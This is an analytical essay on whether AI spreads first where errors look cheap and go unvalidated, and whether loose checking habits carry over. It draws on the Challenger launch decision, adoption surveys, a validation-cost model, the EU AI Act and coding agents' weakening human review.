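# Why low-stakes domains get unvalidated AI first, and what that does to safety culture

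## What low stakes, validation, certification and safety culture mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do much of their work in software development, office tasks and writing. A single mistake in these fields usually looks minor and easy to undo, and organisations often adopt AI there without first testing it systematically. Medical devices, cars and aircraft are subject to formal safety rules because a mistake in one can kill. The question is whether organisations adopt AI first where failure looks minor, whether people there check it too little, and whether their looser habits then spread to hospitals, roads, cockpits and the laboratories that build the AI.

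That question contains three claims, and any of them could be true even if the others are false. The first, about order, is that AI spreads fastest where failure seems to do little harm. Other explanations are that AI models may be better at code and prose than at driving, or that their sellers may have gone where the customers were. Good evidence for the claim would be two fields where AI was about equally capable, but the one with less harmful errors adopted it sooner.

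A separate claim is that norms of checking are weak in low-stakes fields. Minor failures could just as well strengthen those norms, since someone who sees twenty small errors a week soon learns where a tool is weak, while a nuclear plant operator may never see a serious accident in their career. Testing the claim therefore requires evidence of what people do, such as how much of a coding agent's output a programmer still reads. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code and changes files with limited human input.

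Carry-over is the spread of working habits, tools or evidence from a low-stakes use to a high-stakes one. It is the hardest claim to establish. It requires evidence of a route between the two uses: the same staff, the same product in a new market, or a record of success in one use that somebody offers as proof for another. A hospital's failure to test its software is not enough, since hospitals could neglect testing long before AI arrived.

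### Stakes, and the difference between one error and many

Stakes are the harm an error can do, judged by how severe it is, whether it can be reversed and how many people it affects. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, use nearly the same criteria to grade the harms that companies do. A clumsy sentence in a draft memo does little harm, is easy to fix and affects few people. A wrong drug dose may affect only one patient and still do severe and permanent harm.

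A low-stakes domain is one where a typical single error looks minor and easy to undo. Many such errors may still add up to a large loss. Suppose an AI office assistant makes a mistake in one use out of a hundred, each mistake wastes five minutes of somebody's time, and people use the assistant a million times a day. Those 10,000 daily mistakes would waste more than 800 hours of work, though no single user would think a five-minute loss justified a testing programme.

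The sum also holds only if people catch the mistakes and the mistakes are unrelated. But copies of the same software tend to fail in the same way at the same time. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common performance score for AI models), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe how a badly formatted data update to a popular security scanner stopped a large fraction of the world's computers and disrupted transport networks and financial markets. An ordinary formatting error did this much harm because it reached so many computers.

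### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification. They validate it by checking, with evidence from realistic use, that it safely does what its users need.

A model for allocating medical care, cited by Kroll and colleagues, shows the difference between verification and validation. Its developers wanted to find the sickest patients, and they used the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for illness. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underrated their needs. The developers missed this bias even though they had been worried about bias. The model could have passed verification, which would have tested how well it predicted costs. Only validation, which would have compared its results with the patients' actual health, would have exposed the fault.

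Kroll and colleagues point out that engineers often validate one component under assumed conditions, such as a self-driving car's vision model in simulated fog. The component may pass while the whole system, including its users and their habits, still fails.

Certification is a formal finding that a product meets set requirements. A regulator, a body with the regulator's authority, or the manufacturer itself may make that finding. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product complies, and the regulator acts afterwards. Ordinary software needs no approval before sale. A certificate can rest on thorough validation or on very little, depending on the requirements and who gathered the evidence.

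Some industries expect a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Kroll and colleagues use the broader term assurance case. They value it partly because an organisation can name both the people who make the argument and the people who must challenge it.

### Safety culture

The term safety culture dates from 1986, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in a report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. *Safety Culture* (1991), by the same group, defines it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure nuclear safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". Outside the nuclear industry, the term is used more loosely for the shared habits and norms that determine how an organisation treats risk, warnings and dissent.

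The advisers expected every plant manager to read their description and reply, "But this is what we do already". They therefore asked for tangible signs and warned that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically.

Kroll and colleagues object to a different mistake, treating culture as a tool a company can install. "Culture is not an operating system", they write, citing Silbey (2009), *Taming Prometheus*, a review of how people talk about safety and culture. Silbey found that some writers treat culture as an attitude that causes behaviour, and others as something managers can engineer. She prefers to see it as both the product and the setting of what people do, so there is nothing separate to install. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the official dissident, citing experiments on team decisions in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew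 that the dissent was a procedural exercise. A junior pilot may have permission to overrule a senior one, but the permission holds only if the airline has decided beforehand to accept a short-term loss when that happens.

If habits grow out of daily work, a firm cannot easily keep a loose safety culture for its office software and a strict one for its medical products when the same people build both. Either the loose habits or the strict ones could plausibly carry over to the other work.

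### The Challenger launch decision

The best-known account of how a safety culture decays comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. A joint in one of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters had failed. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and neither NASA nor its contractor Morton Thiokol had expected hot gas from the motor to touch them.

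Hot gas eroded a booster O-ring by 0.053 inches on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. When two more joints showed erosion in February 1984, engineers calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA accepted that margin, roughly five per cent, as grounds to fly. In April 1985 a ring lost 0.171 inches. NASA then placed a formal constraint on further launches, and the booster project manager waived it six times in a row.

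The written case for keeping the joint also cited the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had used a similar joint successfully. But the shuttle's designers intended the O-ring to take the brunt of the combustion pressure, unlike Titan's designers. The case therefore applied evidence from one use to another that differed in a critical respect, although neither use was low-stakes.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains that competent engineers kept flying because the danger signals did not seem serious as they arrived. Some were mixed: a flight came back with damage, the next came back with less or none, and the engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. Eventually, damage became so frequent that the engineers took its regularity as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Every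 safe return strengthened this belief, and each review compared new damage with what earlier reviews had accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, the process by which a breach of a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed.

The safe returns were also weak statistical evidence that the next launch would be safe. Challenger's last flight followed 24 shuttle launches without a loss. If each launch had a one in ten chance of being fatal, 24 safe launches in a row would still happen about 8 per cent of the time. If the chance were one in 25, it would happen about 38 per cent of the time.

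On the evening before the launch, with a forecast of about 26 °F for the morning, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly with O-rings colder than 53 °F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. A NASA manager said the advice appalled him. The engineer Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked; he had been trying to get the data since October. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, where one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to put on his "management hat", and they reversed the advice. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund later told the Presidential Commission. In every earlier review, the contractor had to show that it was ready. Reversing that burden of proof meant that missing data counted in favour of launching.

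Some of the data already existed, but the managers had looked only at flights with damaged rings, and among those they saw no pattern by temperature. The Presidential Commission also included the flights without ring damage, a comparison neither NASA nor Thiokol had made. All four launches at 63 °F or below had shown damage, compared with three out of twenty at 66 °F or above.

Vaughan and the Commission disagree about what kind of failure this was. The physicist Richard Feynman, a Commission member, called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette". Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces Vaughan's reply: "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'." She argued that analysis and past success had convinced the engineers that flying was safe. The two readings are easier to reconcile than they sound, because people can sincerely believe a bad inference. But they suggest different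 remedies. If managers gambled, replacing them should help.

NASA did move or retire the managers responsible, but 17 years later it lost the shuttle Columbia after years of accepting damage from falling foam in much the same way. That favours the explanation given by Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the Columbia investigation. The evidence is not conclusive, because NASA had also gone against the Commission's advice by leaving its safety offices dependent on funding from the activities they oversaw.

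### Four mechanisms of drift

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) draws four mechanisms from Vaughan's work and later research on organisational failure and applies them to AI companies. The mechanisms are production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and erosion of independent oversight.

Production pressure gives people a reason to cut the delays that safety work causes, and it gradually shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution. Even under this pressure, NASA always halted flights for a clear threat such as a cracked fuel duct, as Vaughan notes, but it would not delay the schedule to study thoroughly an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Errors that look minor are ambiguous in the same way, which is one reason to take the theory seriously outside rocketry.

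Past success gives false assurance when people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, as NASA did with each returning shuttle.

Structural secrecy is the loss of information as it passes between departments and up a hierarchy, even when no one hides anything. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing on the O-rings named cold as a concern. The Presidential Commission found that by the top-level review, the briefing had been cut to a single chart that left out temperature and cited a backup seal NASA had officially stopped relying on in 1982. Thiokol's written certification for Challenger's boosters did not mention the O-ring problem. Barkett and colleagues use the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as their example. Operators there had got used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them, so the people who could have acted on the faults never learned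 of them.

Overseers lose their independence when they rely on the people they oversee or work too closely with them. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests, and the Presidential Commission found that no one thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion on the eve of the Challenger launch. Barkett and colleagues see the most developed form of this problem in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the regulator's work.

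All of this theory comes from disasters. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them fully, and they say the cases establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". Organisations that drifted for decades without an accident, or that noticed and stopped, leave no comparable record. They cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found the same dynamics in every industry. That suggests the drift is common, but not that it is usually fatal.

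Before an accident, drift is also hard to tell from learning, because an organisation may relax a rule after experience has shown it to be unnecessary. As a partial test for AI companies' safety policies, Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves. The same test is worth applying to any team that cuts back its checks.

The theory is also difficult to apply to low-stakes work because NASA had a written standard to depart from, while a new technology often has none. Barkett and colleagues observe that whatever the industry does then becomes the baseline. A programmer who stops reading a coding agent's changes is giving up an established habit of review, but an office that has never had a rule for checking AI-written text has nothing to deviate from. Weak checking there would reflect a habit that never formed.

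## Where AI is used most, and whether cheap failure explains it

American businesses report the most AI use in software, publishing, finance and professional services, and the least in trades that work mainly with physical things. That order is broadly the same across the main surveys, but the totals differ widely, largely because the surveys define use differently.

### What firms and workers report

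The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses and goes to a sixth of them every two weeks. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It then asked about use "in any of its business functions", and reported rates rose. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) plotted the answers of firms with 250 or more employees: about 12 per cent said yes in September 2025, about 30 per cent in February 2026 and about 40 per cent in October. Only the rise after February is evidence of growth, because the question changed during the earlier one. On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to follow an executive order.

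The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports an AI use rate of 19.8 per cent across the whole economy in early May. The rate was 39.7 per cent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and around 14 per cent in retail. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the national rate has since reached 25.0 per cent, with computing and publishing firms above 60 per cent.

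A bank where one clerk used AI to tidy up an email would answer yes in this survey, and so would a bank that prices its loans with AI. From November 2025 to February 2026 the Bureau therefore added questions about what the AI was for, and about 117,000 businesses responded. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 52 per cent of the firms using AI applied it to sales and marketing, 45 per cent to strategy and business development, and 41 per cent to information technology. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common uses. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, which produces text or images, 85 per cent said it helped with writing or editing, 50 per cent with searching for information and 47 per cent with analysing documents. The response rate was only around 10 per cent, so the figures could be off if firms interested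 in AI were more likely to reply.

A minority of these respondents use AI for coding. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same survey, reports that 34 per cent of generative AI users in the information sector use it for coding and debugging, compared with 24 per cent in professional and technical services and a smaller share across all sectors. Scribner (2026), in *How small businesses are really using AI around the country*, describes a survey of 2,474 owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 64 per cent used AI for written marketing content and 15 per cent for coding, the least common use.

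Other surveys give much higher totals. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms actively used AI, though the executives averaged only an hour and a half a week using it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three American surveys and attributed most of the gap to differences in who responds. About 95 per cent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, and the Census sample resembles that population, while surveys of workers or executives draw more responses from large firms, which use more AI. In a November 2025 survey of workers, 41 per cent used generative AI at work. Finance and professional services again ranked highest among the industries Allen compared, at 63 and 62 per cent of workers.

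### What Anthropic's records add

AI companies can see how people use their products, so they don't have to rely on users' memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by customers who had connected their own systems to Anthropic's Claude models. A tool call is a single action that an AI agent takes through other software, such as running a command or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50 per cent of the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible.

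These figures come from only one vendor and only from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the records, and privacy limits kept the researchers from inspecting them by hand. Anthropic also sampled actions instead of projects. A coding job can involve many file edits while another task needs only a few steps, so software's share of agent projects is probably smaller than its share of actions.

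The 0.8 per cent is also a narrow measure of stakes, because a programmer can reverse a change to code but not a leak of customer data that the change allowed. Claude also rated groups of similar actions for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, the same as responding to fire emergencies and giving out fire safety information. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Coding looks like a low-stakes domain when judged by a typical action, but some coding actions are plainly not low-stakes.

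According to Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026, people in computer and mathematical occupations made up roughly 30 per cent of respondents to its user survey but hold 4 per cent of American jobs. The company calls the survey figure comparable to those occupations' share of Claude usage. The respondents were Claude users who chose to answer, and the company excluded infrequent users, so the survey doesn't measure how common AI use is among programmers in general. But these flaws can't easily explain a sevenfold difference.

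Writing is therefore the use that most firms share, while code dominates the work of agents at this one vendor.

### Cheap failure and its rivals

Cafés and shops are far behind banks in adopting AI, even though a wrong price on a café menu costs next to nothing and a wrong figure in a bank's accounts can cost a great deal. If cheap failure decided which industries adopt AI first, the order would be reversed. The Census figures show this gap, and so does the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses an index built from what companies spend on AI services. Information ranks highest and finance close behind, followed by manufacturing, retail, health care, construction and, at the bottom, accommodation and food services. The quality of the models does not readily account for the gap, since a language model can write a shop's emails about as well as a bank's.

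The form of the work explains where AI is used most, rather than how little harm a failure would do. Most of what a bank handles is already text and numbers on a computer, unlike most of what a restaurant handles. The NC Department of Commerce reports that businesses with no plans to adopt AI most often told the Census Bureau that it was "not applicable" to them, and that the next most common reason was a lack of knowledge about what AI can do. A café owner who has little use for a chatbot doesn't need to consider how much harm its errors could do.

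Banks' use of AI could still fit the idea that AI is adopted first where failure does little harm, if banks use it for low-stakes tasks. Staff may be summarising documents and polishing emails while the old software still handles the accounts. This is plausible, and it fits the prevalence of writing in the Census answers. But it is a narrower claim, about which digital tasks come first, and the surveys offer no direct test because they do not record the consequences of an error in each task. Strategy is harder to explain this way, because a bad strategic decision can ruin a company, yet 45 per cent of AI-using firms apply AI there. Perhaps they only ask for ideas and leave the decision to people, in which case a poor suggestion would do little harm.

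Quick checking is harder to separate from low stakes as an explanation, because an error that someone catches in seconds does little harm. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, and a manager can read a paragraph before sending it. The two explanations are easier to tell apart where errors are hard to spot, as in a search for information, where checking an answer may mean repeating the search. Half of the firms whose employees use generative AI use it for such searches, so people don't use AI only where they can check its output quickly. Quick checking is a stronger explanation for coding, where an agent has to get through many steps without a person and the computer reports many kinds of mistakes as they happen.

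Programmers also built these tools for work they knew. Anthropic notes that software engineers were the first to make and use agents at scale. This largely explains why coding dominates agent traffic while so few small-business owners use AI to code, although small businesses such as bakeries also have little code to write. It does not explain why AI is popular for writing marketing copy.

Nobody needs a licence to write software or an advertisement, but that may not explain why AI arrived early in those fields. It also arrived early in finance, which is heavily regulated, and in professional services, which include lawyers, accountants and engineers. Allen cautions that professional services also include advertising agencies and computer services firms, and the data do not separate them. Still, a licence to practise applies to a person and does not stop a lawyer from using a chatbot. Product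 approval, by contrast, can keep a diagnostic tool off the market until its maker has produced evidence. Such approval probably affects which medical AI products exist more than whether a clinic uses AI at all.

Health care, where mistakes can kill, uses AI at about the average rate or slightly above it. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a consultant's tabulation of Census data, shows that 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, against 24.6 per cent of all businesses. By 1 November, under the survey's new wording, the figures were 25.3 and 25.0 per cent. Doctors' offices and other outpatient services used AI at about twice the rate of nursing and residential homes.

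That conflicts with the spending index, where health care ranks below retail. The St. Louis Fed points out that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software, so one possible reason for the conflict is that health workers use AI their employers do not buy separately. Bonney and colleagues found a similar gap across the whole economy. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, while 18 per cent of firms reported using it in a business function, and some of the worker use occurred without any adoption by the firm. A nurse who opens a free chatbot bypasses the purchasing review in which a hospital might have asked for evidence. Neither set of figures shows whether health workers ask these tools for help with letters or with treatment, which is the crucial question.

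Employers may also be more willing to allow AI without testing it when an individual worker takes the blame for errors, as a lawyer does when signing a brief or a programmer does when submitting a change. None of these surveys measured blame, so this is conjecture.

The evidence suggests that some industries lead in AI use mainly because their work is digital, and that coding leads among uses of agents in large part because programmers know their own trade. Low stakes may well decide which digital tasks people hand over first, but they do not explain why banks use AI more than cafés do.

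### Whether high stakes slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of the cheap-failure explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that "AI diffusion in safety-critical areas is slow" and predict it will stay slow. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them. The predictions include who will commit a crime, make an insurance claim or mistreat a child. In most of these uses, organisations still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Newer and more complex models are rare, and none uses the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

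They see safety as a major reason. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee in testing everything it will meet in use, and they cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did far worse in practice than in its developer's tests. Safety also limits how quickly a system can learn by practice. A program can teach itself chess in hours by playing millions of games against itself, because losing a game does no harm. A self-driving car has to improve on real roads, where its developers can extend each trial only as far as safety allows, so the same process has taken more than two decades. Regulators add further limits.

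The list shows that high stakes did not keep automated judgement out of courts, insurance and child welfare, where simple prediction tools have "proliferated", in Narayanan and Kapoor's word. This is slightly different from the point they use the list to make. At most, high stakes delayed the newer methods, and other causes could have contributed to that delay, such as small datasets or a demand for models that people can understand. Narayanan and Kapoor call for more empirical work on the reasons for such lags.

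Data from 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Anthropic found that most agent actions were low-risk, and suspected that many of the actions in the riskiest groups were tests. Executives who use AI for ninety minutes a week have not given it much consequential work. But adoption is not low in finance, which is near the top of every ranking, or in health care, which is around the national average in the Census survey. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their claim is about consequential tasks, not whole industries, so a clinic that drafts letters with AI is not a counterexample.

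The reply is fair, but the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weaker for general-purpose chatbots, because they apply mainly to products built, tested and sold for a particular purpose. If a hospital brings in a chatbot as an office tool and a doctor asks it about a drug dose, the doctor is using it as a clinical tool, though nobody has deployed a clinical product. Medical AI products can therefore be adopted slowly while medical staff quickly start using ordinary AI with no record of it.

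### When validation pays

A firm that has adopted AI still has to decide whether to validate it. An invented example shows how far a simple calculation of costs can explain the choice. Suppose a firm will use an AI system n times. Without validation the system errs at a rate p, and with validation, and the repairs that follow, at a lower rate q. Each error causes an average loss L, the firm bears a share s of all losses, and validation costs C. A firm that considers only its own money validates when

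s × n × (p − q) × L > C

If a firm uses an AI system a million times and spends $200,000 on validation that cuts the error rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the validation prevents 10,000 errors.

| Loss per error | Share the firm bears | Saving to the firm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | All | $50,000 | Skip |
| $5,000 | All | $50 million | Validate |
| $5, plus $1 million for one error in 10,000 | All | $1.05 million | Validate |
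| $5, plus $1 million for one error in 10,000 | One-tenth | $105,000 | Skip |

In the top row, skipping the test is reasonable because testing would mean spending $200,000 to save $50,000. The lack of a test there is not a sign of a poor safety culture.

The rare million-dollar error changes the answer because it adds an average of $100 to the cost of every error, twenty times the ordinary loss of $5. The firm could easily miss this in a trial. In 10,000 uses the system would make about 200 errors, with about a 2 per cent chance that any of them was the expensive kind. The firm would probably conclude that errors cost $5 and skip validation, much as NASA took each shuttle's safe return as evidence that the shuttle was safe.

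Even a firm that knew about the rare error would skip validation if customers or strangers bore most of the loss. In this example, it would validate only if it bore more than about 19 per cent of the loss. The conjecture about blame is persuasive here because those who escape the loss from an error have little reason to look for it.

A firm's size matters in the same way. If the million uses were divided among a hundred small firms that each bore all their own losses, validation would save each firm $10,500. None would spend $200,000 on it, even though their combined savings would be $1.05 million. The vendor could solve this problem by testing the system once and sharing the results with every customer, though the test would help less if the firms used the system in different ways.

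The formula assumes that the firm knows p and q, though it usually learns these only by testing. It also treats errors as separate events, when one fault may affect every user at once, and it ignores what staff learn from the habit of testing.

### The economic case for going slowly

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also focus on the gap between what a firm loses and what society loses. Their paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, examines how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology that may turn out to be harmful, and which industries should adopt it first.

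In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have seriously harmful uses, which would come to light at an unpredictable moment they call a disaster. After a disaster, it would be better for sectors that have switched to switch back, but some cannot. These sectors suffer continuing damage, which grows as the technology becomes more capable. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

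Each year without a disaster lowers society's estimate of the chance that one lies ahead. The two economists illustrate this with a starting estimate of 20 per cent and an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming. After 20 years without one, the estimate falls to about 8 per cent under their formula.

A planner who cares about the whole of society should let a sector switch when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

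αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. The new technology has usefulness α in the sector and would do damage δ there after a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The discount rate ρ expresses how much less future output counts than present output. The left side is what the sector gains today. The square brackets contain the old output it would lose for good and the amount by which the new technology's damage would exceed its output. The terms in front scale that loss by its likelihood.

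If sectors differ only in δ, those with the least potential damage should adopt first. The others should follow as a disaster comes to seem less likely and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. With damages between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors unable to switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because it also raises the damage a disaster would do. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption.

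Private firms follow the same rule but use their own losses in place of δ, so they switch too early. They may also switch in the wrong order, since the sectors that could do society the most harm are not always those where firms would lose the most. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media platforms. The model therefore predicts that private firms will adopt AI first where failure would cost them little, even if it could do society great harm.

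A uniform tax on the new technology would slow adoption in every sector, but it wouldn't correct the order if the wrong sectors were adopting first. The proposed remedy for that is a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage choose freely whether to adopt and the rest must wait until a set date, when society will know more about the risk.

Several assumptions limit how well the model applies to AI today. Acemoglu and Lensman chose its numbers for illustration and stress how uncertain the true values are. They also assume that a regulator has some idea of the potential damage in each sector, and that people do not mind risk as such, an assumption that matters when possible losses are catastrophic.

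In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether one sector has adopted the technology or all of them have. The model therefore leaves out a common argument for starting in low-stakes domains, which is that people will find the faults there without much harm. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach society about misuse and safe use, or might increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to future work.

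The model also adds up damage separately for each sector, which assumes that nothing done in an office affects a hospital. If careless habits spread from offices to hospitals, the office's true δ includes some of the resulting harm in hospitals, which weakens the case for letting offices adopt AI freely. The case is stronger if careful habits spread instead.

### How the European Union sorts uses by risk

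Acemoglu and Lensman see their results as supporting the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which sets different rules for different uses. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) traces this approach to the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks. The Act bans some practices outright. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and users of some lower-risk systems, such as chatbots, must be told that they are dealing with AI. Most other uses face few obligations. General-purpose models have separate rules.

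An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The Act can therefore treat two systems in the same industry differently. Annex III covers a bank's tool for scoring borrowers, for example, but not the chatbot that drafts the bank's emails. This approach fits the evidence on adoption better than any ranking of whole sectors would.

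Article 6(3), as given in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no "significant risk of harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights" of people, including by not materially influencing a decision. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies for the exemption.

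According to the law firm Freshfields' account of the Commission's guidelines, providers use a filter to "self-declare" that their own systems are not high-risk. Its examples of narrow procedural tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting documents into categories. If an AI agent has several parts, a part can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is truly separable and does nothing towards the high-risk purpose.

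This lets providers certify their own systems as low-stakes, on the assumption that preparatory work does little harm. The Act's explanation of the preparatory exemption, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers indexing, searching, speech processing and the translation of initial documents, because their possible impact on the later assessment is "very low". That is surely right for most files, but an official who decides an asylum claim from a translated statement may have no way of noticing that the translation dropped a "not". In principle, a system that poses a significant risk does not qualify for the exemption, but the provider makes that judgement first and has a commercial interest in the result.

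The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). Other parts of the Act went ahead, with a new set of obligations starting on 2 August 2026 (El Español, *El AI Act entra en una nueva fase*, 2026). The European Parliament presented the changes as simplification that kept the Act's risk-based approach. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and criticises the changes for the opposite reason to most safety advocates. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls them largely cosmetic and says "Brussels only bought (itself) more time".

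Narayanan and Kapoor name the Act among the rules that slow AI in consequential tasks. Because of the delay, though, nobody yet has to meet its high-risk requirements, so any caution visible in 2026 cannot come from complying with them. Companies may have held back in anticipation, but older rules, such as those for medical devices, are a likelier cause.

The new timetable also reverses the order in the sandbox Acemoglu and Lensman propose. They would delay potentially harmful uses until experience has shown the technology to be reasonably safe. Under the amended Act, a company can use AI to screen job applicants now, subject to existing laws such as those on discrimination and data protection, but the Act's own requirements for that use don't apply until December 2027.

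## Coding agents: how human review weakened, and where firms restored it

A programmer can sell a payroll program or a hotel booking site as soon as it is finished, without a licence or a regulator's approval. Customers depend instead on programmers' habits of testing their code, reading one another's changes and monitoring the program once people are using it. Coding agents make those habits harder to maintain because they produce changes faster than anyone can read them.

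### Release first, repair later

Software makers can send a correction to every customer within hours, so they can release early and fix faults as they appear. Majors (2026), in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, gives one maxim of the trade: "Test in prod, or live a lie." "Prod" is short for production, the live system that customers use. Majors, who works on keeping such systems running, argues that engineers' mental picture of a program always differs from what its users experience, and that only the live system gives real evidence. Testing in production is a kind of validation, but customers aren't asked whether they want to take part.

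AI has shortened the development cycle. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that one Amazon team took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. Orosz (2026) reports in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* that Anthropic built its office assistant Claude Cowork in ten days. He also describes a fault on the company's main website that, on every visit, wiped the first words a paying customer had typed. Retyping two words takes only a few seconds, and Anthropic fixed the fault within three days once his complaint had spread online. Orosz thinks the haste made business sense because the company could fix such faults after launch and still be months ahead of its rivals.

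Some software faults cause harm that a later fix cannot undo. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, calls an error benign if it can be fixed afterwards, such as a misaligned button or a wrong discount. He contrasts these errors with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave patients fatal overdoses. He also lists a traffic signal stuck at red as benign, but it is not benign if it holds up an ambulance.

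Contracts shift much of the loss onto the customer. Software under the MIT License, one of the most common open-source licences, comes "as is", without warranty. Commercial terms often cap what a customer can recover at the fees paid. The seller's share of the loss, s in the formula for when validation pays, is therefore small.

Two new European laws change part of this. The Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if the victim cannot show negligence. No contract can exclude that liability. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used purely for business, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. A company whose agent wipes its sales records cannot claim, and neither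 can a shopper who is unable to reach a website for six hours. The Directive therefore raises the seller's share of the loss from the rare error that hurts somebody, but does not change who bears the loss from most everyday coding errors.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, makers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027, when the main requirements take effect, they will also have to assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable flaws and supply security fixes, normally for at least five years. Most makers may assess their own products, so ordinary software will be largely self-certified. The Act also covers security rather than whether, for example, a payroll program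 adds up correctly, and neither law requires anyone to read the code that an agent writes.

### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its coding agent, use it for an average of 20 hours a week. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before acting. Users could let it run without asking, and they did so more often the longer they had used it.

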